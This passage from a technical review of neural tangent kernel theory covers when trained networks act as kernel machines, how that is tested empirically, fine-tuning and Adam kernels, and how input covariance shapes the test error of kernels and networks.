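The tangent-kernel formula depends on homogeneity. Biases and shortcut connections generally break Euler's identity for the whole network, so the formula fails. The output layer's formula still holds in any network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden activations, as long as weight decay applies to those output weights. But it means only that the last layer performs ridge regression on the features from the other layers.

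### Classification without weight decay

Classifiers can become kernel machines without weight decay. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and the loss is ∑_i exp(−y_i f(x_i)). Once this loss falls below 1, the network classifies every training example correctly, and the loss then goes to zero while the weights grow without limit. The sign of the output depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

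Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that any direction the weights approach is the direction of a stationary point of the problem of minimizing ½|θ|² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example. This problem is equivalent to maximizing the margin, the smallest value of y_i f(x_i), for weights of fixed length. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the weights do approach a single direction. Neither proof restricts the network's width or the inputs' covariance.

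At a stationary point of the constrained problem,

θ = ∑_i μ_i y_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ,

where μ_i ≥ 0, and μ_i = 0 unless y_i f(x_i) = 1. Taking the inner product with ∂f(x)/∂θ and using Euler's identity gives

f(x) = (1/κ) ∑_i μ_i y_i K(x, x_i).

This function is a support-vector machine, the standard maximum-margin kernel classifier, with the final tangent kernel. With the gradients held fixed, the support-vector machine's weight vector is the shortest vector v with y_i v·∂f(x_i)/∂θ ≥ 1 for every example. By Euler's identity, v = θ/κ gives the outputs f(x_i), so it satisfies the constraints. It is also a stationary point of this problem, and therefore the solution, because the problem is convex. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li's version requires a suitable choice of gradient for training inputs that lie exactly at a unit's kink.

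As with weight decay, the weight vector ends up parallel to the negative gradient of the training loss. Under weight decay, the λθ term causes this alignment. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the angle between the two vectors goes to zero without weight decay for classifiers whose gradients vary smoothly enough.

In practice, training stops far from this limit, because the weights grow only as (log t)^(1/κ). With κ = 2, extending training from 10⁴ to 10⁸ units of time makes them about 1.4 times as large. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs. At a constant learning rate, its normalized margin reached about 0.00018 and was still rising. When they instead increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012, with the training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

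Ji and Telgarsky compared a network of width 10,000 with the maximum-margin classifier of its initial kernel on two-dimensional data. The network's decision surface differed from that classifier's and kept changing long after the network classified every training point correctly. A network that has just reached perfect training accuracy therefore need not be close to a support-vector machine in either kernel.

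The stationary point may not have the largest possible margin either, because the constraints are not convex in the weights. The support-vector machine is optimal for the network's final kernel, but another kernel might allow a larger margin.

Changing the optimizer can break the argument. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin with a general norm of the weights instead of the Euclidean norm. The left side of the stationarity condition is then a gradient of half the squared norm, which equals θ only when the norm is Euclidean. The step to a kernel machine applies Euler's identity to θ, so it no longer follows.

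### What the kernel form explains

The formula f(x) = k(x)e/(κλP) expresses each prediction as an exact sum of contributions from the training examples. Each example contributes in proportion to its similarity to x multiplied by its remaining training error. If two examples are equally similar to x and have errors of 0.1 and 0.01, the first contributes ten times as much as the second. In the classification version, only the examples at the margin contribute.

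Every stationary point satisfies the kernel formula, including poor local minima and the point where all weights are zero, so the formula cannot be used to tell good solutions from bad ones. It also does not determine which kernel the network will learn. For a ReLU network trained on one input, Lauditi and colleagues found that the stationary conditions fix the final error at λ/γ0 and the mean square of h at γ0 − λ, but allow infinitely many distributions of h. They also trained a linear network with initial weights drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a normal one. The final distribution satisfied the stationary conditions but was not normal, so it still depended on the initial distribution.

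Theories of test error for kernel regression usually assume that the kernel is independent of the training labels. The final kernel depends on them, so its good fit to the training labels is not evidence that it will predict new ones.

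## Testing the kernel description on trained networks

Regression with any invertible kernel reproduces the training targets, so only new inputs can show whether a trained network computes the same function as a kernel predictor. The test has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, and save its weights before training, at several times during training and at the end.
2. For each set of saved weights, compute the gradients of the output on the training inputs and on held-out inputs, and multiply them to get K and k(x).
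3. Fit each kernel to the training targets by regression, f_0(x) + k(x) K⁻¹ (y − f_0). For a homogeneous network trained with weight decay, use k(x) (K + κλP·I)⁻¹ y instead.
4. Compare the outputs of each regression with those of the trained network on the held-out inputs, one input at a time.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, compared networks with both their initial and final kernels in this way, on 2,000 held-out points. They subtracted the untrained function from the network, so that f_0 = 0. Without the subtraction, a lazy network with a large output scale performs kernel regression on the shifted targets y − f_0, and the shift acts like random noise. They also trained until the loss was about 10⁻⁶. A network stopped much earlier differs from exact regression even if its kernel never changes.

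Linearizing a network around its final weights always passes the test. As Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, the linearized model starts with the trained network's accuracy. It is the trained function plus a correction, and if the training loss is already zero, the correction stays zero. Kernel regression omits the trained function and has to reconstruct it from the gradients. Experiments that freeze the kernel partway through training and then continue with linearized training, such as those of Fort and colleagues, fall in between, and a later freeze builds in more of the agreement.

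### When high agreement misleads

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two classifiers by counting the test images they label differently and dividing by the number expected if their errors were independent. With ten classes, two classifiers that each have a 10% error rate and make independent errors would disagree on about 19% of the images. If two classifiers with that error rate disagree on 5%, their distance is about 0.26.

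A correlation between outputs has a similar weakness. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and two models each predict the label plus an independent error of variance 0.1. Their outputs have a correlation of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, even though their errors are unrelated. Correlating the errors f(x) − y instead removes the shared target and gives zero here. The initial kernel is also a useful baseline, since kernel regression with it often does well on easy tasks.

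Comparisons between kernel matrices can mislead even more, because the cosine between two tangent kernel matrices is never negative. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how high a correlation a scrambled control can reach. They trained a fully connected network on standard normal inputs, with a target that depended on only five input coordinates. They compared WᵀW, where W is the first-layer weight matrix, with the average outer product of the network's gradients with respect to its inputs. This second matrix has the form WᵀQW, and its correlation with WᵀW was 0.93. When they replaced Q with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation was still 0.53. The evidence for learned structure is therefore the gap between 0.53 and 0.93.

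Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a constant component shared by two kernels can hide their differences. Suppose two training examples have labels 1 and −1, kernel A has 11 on the diagonal and 9 off it, and every entry of kernel B is 10. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.995, but A can fit the labels and B cannot. Centering, which subtracts the row and column means, turns B into zero and leaves A proportional to yyᵀ, where y is the vector of labels.

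Centered similarity scores can still miss feature learning. In 2022, Atanasov and colleagues found that the centered similarity between initial and final kernels was nearly the same across all the output scales and training set sizes they tested, although some networks had clearly learned features. Only a few directions of the kernel had become more aligned with the task, and the others dominated the score. They instead used yᵀKy/(|y|² Tr K) on test inputs, which did detect the change. A high similarity between the initial and final kernels is therefore weak evidence that training was lazy.

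A kernel that aligns well with the training labels also does not guarantee good predictions. Canatar and Pehlevan trained 48 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with squared error and kept the 36 that reached a training accuracy above 95%. Those 36 had test accuracies from 58.2% to 94.7%. One network had a test accuracy of only 75.2%, even though the kernels of its last two layers' activations had an alignment of nearly 1 with the training labels. Across all the networks, test accuracy correlated more strongly with the alignment on test images (0.85) than with the alignment on training images (0.53).

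### The size of the kernel matrix

A network with C outputs has a C × C block of kernel values for each pair of inputs, so the full matrix for P inputs has PC rows. For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 500,000 rows and takes up about 1,000 gigabytes in single precision.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, shrank the kernel matrix by computing the kernel of a single output and using it for every class. For CIFAR-10, the matrix then takes about 10 gigabytes, and one factorization serves all ten regressions. The shortcut is justified because their networks had new, randomly initialized output layers. The inner product between the gradients of two different outputs therefore contains products of independent random output weights, and averages to zero. Training correlates the output weights of different classes, so the shortcut is less safe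 for a kernel computed after training. Vyas and colleagues avoided the problem by using two-class tasks with a single output.

The gradients can take up more memory than the kernel. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, gives the example of a language model with 100 million parameters, whose gradients for 1,000 inputs and 100 classes would fill 40,000 gigabytes. Her method never stores them. If J is the matrix of gradients, the kernel is K = JJᵀ, so Kv = J(Jᵀv) for any vector v, and automatic differentiation can compute each of the two products directly. The Lanczos algorithm, which finds the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, needs only products of K with a vector, and Lin uses 2k of these to approximate the top k eigenvectors.

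A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. Lin avoids computing gradients for all of these outputs by taking gradients of the last hidden layer, which is usually much narrower, and recovering the eigenvectors of the full kernel from the matrix that maps this layer to the outputs.

The kernel summed over all parameters can also mostly reflect the layer whose kernel is largest. In a small transformer without layer normalization, Lin found that the kernels of different layers differed in size by orders of magnitude, so she analysed each layer's kernel separately.

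### Squared error or cross-entropy

Most tests use squared error because it gives kernel regression a closed-form solution, with labels of +1 and −1 or one target per class. Under cross-entropy, the errors in the equation for df/dt are the differences between labels and predicted probabilities. The probabilities depend nonlinearly on the outputs, so even a constant kernel gives no closed-form solution like k(x) K⁻¹ y.

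Cross-entropy training also has no natural end point, because the network's output keeps growing for as long as training continues. In a two-class network, the output rises from 4.6 to 6.9 as the probability of the correct label rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The regression's targets stay at ±1, so a comparison of raw outputs would fail even if the kernel had not changed. One can instead train the linearized model with cross-entropy and stop it at the same loss as the network, or compare only the predicted labels, which is a weaker test.

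### The kernel that Adam implies

Adam gives each parameter its own step size, but its kernel has a simpler form early in training. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its absolute value plus a small constant, so every weight moves by nearly the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) therefore replaces Adam with SignGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient at every step. In its experiments, SignGD fine-tuned language models about as well as Adam.

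With one example x′ per step, the corresponding kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∂f(x)/∂θ · sign(∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where the sign applies to each entry. This kernel is not symmetric. Suppose the network has two weights, with gradients (2, 0.1) on x and (1, −3) on x′. A step on x′ then changes the output on x with strength 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, while a step on x changes the output on x′ with strength 1 − 3 = −2. The plain tangent kernel is 1.7 in both directions. Regression with an asymmetric kernel is difficult, so *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* also uses a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. *MLP Fusion* (2023), a method for compressing language models before fine-tuning, uses the asymmetric kernel as its approximation of early training with Adam.

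The approximation can fail when a step uses several examples, because Adam acts on the sum of their gradients, and the sign of that sum can differ from the sum of their signs. If two examples have gradients 3 and −1 for some weight, the weight moves by a full step, even though their separate signs would cancel. The change in an output is then no longer a sum of contributions from single examples. According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, concurrent work showed that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large, for example late in training.

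### Fixed and evolving kernels on images

Image classifiers usually train on normalized images. Normalization subtracts a mean and divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, but it does not whiten the images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 4 and a correlation of 0.9. The variances along their principal directions are 7.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 19. Dividing both pixels by their standard deviation of 2 changes these variances to 1.9 and 0.1, which leaves the ratio at 19. The descriptions of the image experiments in the rest of this section include no whitening step, so the inputs were presumably about as anisotropic as natural images usually are.

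Fort and colleagues used the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine between the kernel matrices at two times, to measure how much the kernel's shape changed. They divided the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart by that interval to get the kernel velocity, which dropped during the first few epochs and then settled at a low level.

The drop coincided with another change, which Fort and colleagues found by copying a network partway through training and training the copies on differently ordered data. If they copied the network in the first epoch or two, the copies ended in different regions of low error, with higher error on the straight line between their weights. If they copied it after two to five epochs, the error along that line was almost no higher than at its ends.

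Fort and colleagues also tested whether large training steps cause the mismatch between networks and frozen kernels. From the same starting points, they continued with either linearized training or ordinary training at a very low learning rate. The low-rate training did better only when it started in the first few epochs. After that, a frozen kernel described training with small steps well, although networks trained at the usual learning rate kept their advantage for longer. Part of the late mismatch therefore comes from the step size, which the gradient flow equations leave out.

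Vyas and colleagues questioned whether the kernel's progress slows after the first epochs. They trained a convolutional network on 64,000 synthetic images of dogs and horses that resemble CIFAR-10, extracted the kernel at many points in training and refitted each one to the whole training set. The kernel's test error was constant for about 140 batches, or half an epoch. It then followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, until the training error dropped below 5% at epoch 32. On ordinary axes, a power law looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one. If the error falls as t^(−0.3), it halves between epochs 1 and 10 and halves again between epochs 10 and 100. Vyas and colleagues consider their data compatible with those of Fort and colleagues. The two groups also measured different things, and a kernel can change shape at a constant rate while its test error improves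 by ever smaller amounts.

Their other experiments tested how much training data is needed to form the kernel. Here K_m is the final kernel of a network trained on m examples.

- When they fitted K_n to the same n examples, its test error closely followed the network's. Fresh examples gave similar results.
- When they fitted K_m to only 500 examples, the error kept falling as m rose from 500 to 1,024,000.
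- When they held the kernel fixed at K_m for m = 16,000 or 64,000 and varied the number of examples n used in the regression, the error fell as n^(−0.103) and n^(−0.097). The network's error fell as n^(−0.307).

Tenfold more data thus halves the network's error but lowers the fixed kernel's error by only about a fifth. The small exponents do not mean that these kernels are poor, since a kernel that already contains what a network learned from 64,000 images has less to gain from the first few thousand examples in the regression. K_64k did better than K_16k. The result does rule out a kernel that stops improving at some moderate amount of data and explains the network's learning curve from then on.

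The close match for K_n is compatible with the result for raw CIFAR-10 images in the partial-whitening series, where the final kernel clearly departed from the network. Vyas and colleagues compared error rates, while the comparison in the partial-whitening series was based on individual outputs. Two functions can differ on many inputs and still misclassify the same share of them.

### Learning curves from the final kernel

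Atanasov and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of outputs in 2022. They trained ReLU networks, mostly with three weight layers, to learn a polynomial of one direction of the input. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, so their variance was equal in all directions, as if whitened. Widths ranged from about 30 to 2,150 and training sets from 30 to 10,000 examples. For each setting they trained 400 networks, pairing each of 20 datasets with each of 20 random initializations.

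The test error of regression with the final kernel matched the network's learning curve at every output scale. Individual predictions also matched at widths of 177 and 1,000, while the initial kernel did not match networks with small output scales. The final kernel's match was inevitable at large output scales because the kernel hardly changed during training.

The smallest output multiplier was α = 0.1. In this parameterization γ0 = 1/(α√N), which is about 0.75 at width 177 and 0.3 at width 1,000, so the result covers lazy and moderately rich networks. The inputs were isotropic, and silent alignment would predict a match in that case, so the experiment could not detect a failure caused by anisotropy.

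The entries of a network's tangent kernel depend on its random starting weights, with a variance of order 1/N at width N, so a test has to compare each trained network with its own final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues averaged the final kernels of many width-100 networks and performed one regression with the average, which gave a lower test error than averaging the networks' predictions.

### The cone effect

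*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the slow phase that Fort and colleagues had found. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers (ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet) on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured kernel distances over many intervals. After roughly 2,000 steps, the distance between the current kernel and an earlier reference kernel rose and then levelled off, at about the same value for reference points at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. The kernel therefore keeps changing, but only within a narrow range of shapes, which Zhou and colleagues call a cone.

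Distances alone cannot distinguish learning from random jitter, which would produce the same plateau. Suppose minibatch noise adds an independent random matrix, 0.3 times the kernel's size, to a fixed kernel at each time. Any two snapshots then have a distance of about 0.08, however much time separates them.

The evidence for learning is an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues trained a network normally for t steps, then switched to linearized training until step 10,000. Test accuracy generally rose with t, especially for t above 2,000. As t approaches 10,000, the switched model becomes the normally trained one, so the curve shows that normal training in the late phase improves on a frozen kernel. It does not show which feature of normal training is responsible, though the low-learning-rate comparison by Fort and colleagues suggests that step size plays a part.

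Zhou and colleagues disagree with the earlier two-phase hypothesis less than their description of it suggests. They describe it as predicting lazy training in the second phase, but Fort and colleagues also observed a kernel that kept changing slowly and a frozen kernel that needed 30 epochs or more to catch up. Zhou and colleagues also report a counterexample in which the kernel changed throughout training without visible phases, so the cone is not universal.

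Movement within the cone matters for the final-kernel predictor only to the extent that it changes the regression weights while the network is still fitting its training data. Zhou and colleagues did not run that regression, but on these unwhitened images the movement and the fitting probably overlap.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a network that has already learned from other data, is a natural candidate for lazy training. In the lazy criterion R = |f_0 − y| · |D²f|/|Df|², a pretrained network can have a small numerator because its outputs start near the targets, and a large denominator because its gradients already respond to useful features. The initial kernel is then the kernel at the pretrained weights, which can be very far from that of a random network.

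Wei and colleagues tested the kernel description on residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared the test errors of full fine-tuning, regression on the pretrained tangent kernel, and linear regression on the last layer's activations.

| Network and task | Last layer only | Pretrained tangent kernel | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gap that the kernel closes |
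|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 75% |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 67% |

The kernel closes 66% to 83% of the gap between the last layer and full fine-tuning, but it still makes 19% to 56% more errors than fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues computed the kernel before fine-tuning, so these results are not evidence that final kernels match trained networks, although later work, including the 2022 paper by Atanasov and colleagues, cites them as such. The remaining gap reflects both kernel changes during fine-tuning and the single-output approximation. The images were not whitened, but this matters less here than for silent alignment, because the order in which the network fits directions makes no difference if the kernel barely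 changes.

The theory for transformers is consistent with this. According to *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), the tangent kernel of a sufficiently wide network with transformer decoder layers stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights. Like the theorem for random starting weights, this result applies to large widths, and the table shows that residual networks of practical size are only partly lazy. *MLP Fusion* describes the kernel as capturing the fine-tuning dynamics of language models in some cases.

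Whitening has no direct counterpart in a language model, because the inputs are tokens and the first layer converts each token to a learned vector. The covariance of the later layers' inputs therefore depends on training, and in fine-tuning it comes from the pretrained weights.

### Kernels of transformers trained from scratch

Measurements on transformers are still sparse. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten training images for 800 epochs. The kernel's difference from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and the 10 × 10 matrix showed no visible change from epoch 219 onward. This matrix has only 55 distinct entries, so the kernel could still have been changing in directions that ten images do not distinguish. The experiment also did not compare the network with kernel regression, and the trained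 network is a kernel predictor only if it does most of its fitting after the kernel settles.

Lin used the final kernel to look for features that the network has learned. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix assigns one number to every input in a dataset, so it can serve as a candidate feature. She tested the idea on addition modulo the prime p = 29, a task with known solutions. Each input is a pair of numbers a and b, and the label is the remainder of a + b after division by p.

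The first network had one hidden layer with squared activations and was trained with squared error. It received a and b as separate one-hot vectors. Over all pairs, these inputs have equal variance in 56 directions and no variance in the other two, so they are already whitened. The final kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues.

- The eigenvectors of the first group spanned the waves (sines and cosines) in a and in b, which the first layer computes. The overlap with the waves in a was 27.5 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.
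- The eigenvectors of the second group spanned the waves in a + b and a − b. The overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.5 out of 28.

The first match is less informative than its score suggests. Together, the waves in a of all frequencies span every mean-zero function of a, so any kernel whose leading eigenvectors are functions of a alone or b alone would score just as high. Lin notes that this match exists before training. Likewise, the waves in a + b span all mean-zero functions of the label, so the second match is a form of kernel-target alignment. The second match was small at the start and grew during training.

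The network fitted its training set early, but its test accuracy jumped from 0% to 100% only between epochs 75 and 100, a delay known as grokking. The kernel kept becoming more aligned with the labels until about the end of the jump. These late changes could still affect the learned function because the network trained with weight decay. The network has no biases and is homogeneous of degree 3, so under ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, its stationary point would be exactly a kernel predictor that uses the final kernel. Lin used AdamW, a variant of Adam with its own form of weight decay, to which the proof of this result does not apply.

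A one-layer transformer on the same task gives stronger evidence for learned features, because it uses only a few frequencies, which differ between random seeds. In the run Lin analysed, these were 1 and 12. The leading eigenvectors of three of the layer kernels overlapped with the waves at these frequencies by about 3.9 out of 4, compared with about 0.15 for random vectors. In Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 270 million parameters, Lin found that the top eigenvectors on short children's stories matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components of the model's activations did. None of these tests requires the network to be a kernel predictor, and Lin describes her hypothesis as an empirical conjecture.

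### Attributing outputs to training examples

For a homogeneous network at a stationary point with weight decay, the formula f(x) = ∑_i K(x, x_i) e_i/(κλP) writes each output exactly as a sum of contributions from the training examples. With the kernel held fixed, the formula cannot exactly predict how the output would change if one training label changed, because the new label would also change the final kernel.

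Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, give the exact local answer. Let g_i be the gradient of the output on training input i at the final weights. The derivative of the output on input j with respect to the label of input i is

(1/P) g_jᵀ (G + Δ + λI)⁻¹ g_i,

where G is the average of g_i g_iᵀ and Δ is the average of the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by f(x_i) − y_i. Without Δ, this would be the answer for the network linearized at its final weights. Δ is zero for models that are linear in their parameters, and small when the training errors or the second derivatives are small.

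In the two-weight network f = aw with λ = 0.1 and target 1, the output is 0.9. Raising the target to 1.01 raises the output to 0.91, so the derivative is 1. The formula also gives 1.8/1.8 = 1, because |g|² is 1.8 and the terms Δ and λI cancel in the direction of g. The linearized network leaves out Δ and gives 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95, which is too low because it does not account for the growth of the kernel.

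Influence functions, a standard method for attributing a model's outputs to its training data, also place an inverse matrix of second derivatives between two gradients. Lin notes that this inverse suppresses the directions with the largest gradients, which dominate the top eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. If G has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and λ is negligible, the inverse gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. A training example that is very similar to x under the tangent kernel can therefore have little influence on the output at x.

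## Input covariance and the test error of kernels and networks

Whitened inputs bring a trained network closer to the predictor given by its final kernel, but they can also raise its test error. A close match to a kernel predictor therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on new inputs.

### What a fixed kernel learns from P examples

An eigenfunction of a kernel K is a function φ for which the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over random inputs x′ equals ωφ(x), where the number ω is its eigenvalue. For the linear kernel x·x′, the eigenfunctions are the coordinates of x along the principal directions of the input covariance Σ, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. One can write a target function as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, and kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn the terms with larger eigenvalues.

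Random matrix theory turns this into a formula for the average test error. Watanabe and colleagues state it for linear regression, and Karkada and colleagues use an equivalent theory for general kernels. Suppose the targets contain no noise, the regression has no ridge term and the kernel has more than P eigenfunctions. Let ζ be the number that solves

(1/P) ∑_i ω_i/(ω_i + ζ) = 1.

Kernel regression then recovers, on average, a fraction g_i = ω_i/(ω_i + ζ) of component i. If component i contributes v_i² to the variance of the target, the test error is

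∑_i (1 − g_i)² v_i² / (1 − (1/P) ∑_i g_i²).

For example, if a linear kernel has twice as many dimensions as examples, with variance 10 in half of the directions and 0.1 in the other half, then ζ = 1. Regression then recovers 91% of the target along a high-variance direction but only 9% along a low-variance one. The table gives the test error as a share of the target's variance.

| Directions that carry the target | Raw inputs | Inputs whitened with the true covariance |
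|---|---|---|
| High variance | 5% | 50% |
| Low variance | 500% | 50% |

An error above 100% is worse than the error from predicting zero everywhere. It occurs because an exact fit to the training data attributes much of the target to the wrong directions. A strong ridge term would reduce the error to about 100%. Anisotropy can thus lower or raise the error of a fixed kernel by a factor of ten, depending on which input directions the target depends on.

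### One enlarged input direction

Watanabe and colleagues worked out the formula for the spiked covariance Σ = I + ρμμᵀ, whose training dynamics in linear networks an earlier section described. For a target β of size 1 with overlap A = μ·β, and more dimensions than examples, the test error is

(1 − P/D) [1 − A² (1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρP/D)²)].

Let D = 3P, ρ = 20 and A = 0.5. The last fraction is 21/7.67², or 0.357, so the bracket is 0.839 and the error is 0.56. The variance of the targets is 1 + ρA² = 6, so the relative error is 9%, compared with 67% for isotropic inputs. Most of this improvement comes from the larger target variance, since the absolute error falls only from 0.67 to 0.56. If β is perpendicular to the spike, the spike changes neither the absolute nor the relative error.

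In simulations with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units, the errors of trained two-layer linear networks closely matched the formula. Plain linear regression would have the same error, because both end at the minimum-norm solution. Any advantage of feature learning must therefore come from nonlinear networks or regularization.

### The Hermite approximation

Many nonlinear kernels are rotation-invariant, which means that K(x, x′) depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product. The Gaussian kernel is an example, and so is the initial tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network. For inputs of roughly equal length, such a kernel is close to a power series

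K(x, x′) = ∑_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (x·x′)^ℓ.

Karkada and colleagues proposed an approximation for the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. Let Λ_i be the input variance along principal direction i, and let z_i be the coordinate in that direction divided by √Λ_i. The eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in the z_i. The first three Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Each eigenvalue is a coefficient c_ℓ, which depends on the total degree ℓ, times one factor of Λ_i for each power of z_i. For example, z_1 has eigenvalue c_1Λ_1, z_1z_2 has c_2Λ_1Λ_2, and (z_1² − 1)/√2 has c_2Λ_1².

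For one-dimensional inputs of variance v, a Gaussian kernel of width w much larger than √v is approximately an inner product of the polynomial features 1, x/w, x²/(√2w²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before.

- The constant function is the first eigenfunction, with an eigenvalue near 1.
- The next is x/√v, with eigenvalue v/w².
- The third has to involve x², but x² is not orthogonal to the constant. Subtracting the overlap leaves (x²/v − 1)/√2, with eigenvalue v²/w⁴.

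On natural images, the approximation interleaves the eigenvalues of functions of different degrees. If Λ_1 = 1 and c_2 = 0.1c_1, a quadratic function of CIFAR-10's leading coordinate has eigenvalue 0.1c_1. A linear function of the hundredth coordinate, which has 1/380 of the leading coordinate's variance, has eigenvalue 0.0026c_1. The kernel therefore learns the quadratic function long before the linear one. Whitening would put all 3,072 linear functions ahead of the roughly 4.7 million quadratic ones, which would have equal or similar eigenvalues.

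Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases and tested when it fails. It requires the coefficients c_ℓ to fall quickly with ℓ and the data to be roughly Gaussian. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU tangent kernel, the inputs must also have a high effective dimension, so that they all have similar lengths. Agreement was best on CIFAR images and worsened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then MNIST, then tabular data, so the theory worked better on more complex datasets.

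Predicting a learning curve also requires the target's components. Karkada and colleagues estimated them from labelled samples, after making the Hermite polynomials orthogonal on the data. They then used only these components and the covariance to predict the test error of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (a larger set of CIFAR-like images), SVHN and ImageNet, without computing a kernel matrix. The targets included synthetic polynomials and real labels reduced to two classes.

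Networks that learn features also learn components with larger kernel eigenvalues first, but the differences in speed are smaller. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on single Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images and of Gaussian inputs. The time to reach a test error of 0.1 scaled as 1/√ω, where ω is the polynomial's eigenvalue under the fixed kernel. Gradient flow with the fixed kernel takes time proportional to 1/ω. A component with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller thus takes 10,000 times as long to learn with the fixed kernel and about 100 times as long with the network.

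When the target is linear, the square root follows from the early phase of training in the two-layer linear network, which lasts a time proportional to 1/|sΣβ|. For the target z_i, the coefficient of the input is 1/√Λ_i, and multiplying by the variance Λ_i gives |sΣβ| = √Λ_i.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

Around 2020, kernels came close to networks on several image datasets, but theorists had constructed targets that networks learn easily and kernels do not. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reconciled these seemingly contradictory results through the input covariance.

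In their model, the target depends only on the projection of the input onto d0 directions. The inputs have variance r² along these directions and variance 1 along all others. The difficulty for a rotation-invariant kernel depends on

D_eff = max(d0, D/r²),

which is not the effective dimension used so far. With P between D_eff^ℓ and D_eff^(ℓ+1), apart from logarithmic factors and narrow margins, kernel regression learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less. For D = 1,000 and d0 = 10, the number of examples needed for a quadratic target is roughly as follows.

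| Variance r² of the relevant directions | D_eff | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (isotropic) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

On isotropic inputs, the kernel gives every direction the same eigenvalue, so it has to learn all quadratic functions of 1,000 variables to find the few that matter. A network can instead turn its first-layer weights towards the relevant directions. The gap is largest when the target is a single hidden unit. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, a network with one unit learns this target from about D log D examples, whereas the test error of kernel regression stays above a fixed level for any number of examples polynomial in D. The gap narrows when the inputs have large variance in the relevant directions, because the kernel then already gives those directions more weight.

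Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing. They added noise to the high-frequency components of both training and test images, which makes the covariance more isotropic. On the clean images, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units, its linearized versions and kernel regression had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel methods' accuracy dropped quickly, while the network's dropped much less. The noise also destroys information in the images, which probably explains part of the network's decline. This loss of information cannot explain the gap between the methods, because they all received the same images.

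### One large gradient step

One gradient step is enough to separate a network from fixed kernels. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with standard normal inputs and a target g(β·x) that depends on a single direction. They take one gradient step on the first layer, then fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples, with the number of examples, the input dimension and the width growing at the same rate.

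In this setting, neither rotation-invariant kernels nor the network's two initial kernels can do better than the best linear function of the input. If the linear part of g accounts for 60% of its variance, at least 40% of the variance remains as test error. The first gradient step can change this because the gradient is approximately a rank-one matrix proportional to Xᵀy aᵀ, where the rows of X are here the training inputs. All hidden units therefore move along the same direction Xᵀy, each by an amount proportional to its output weight.

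The result depends on the step size.

- With a step of order 1, each weight vector moves by about 1/√N of its length, or 1% for 10,000 units. The test error falls below that of the initial kernel but stays above that of the best linear function.
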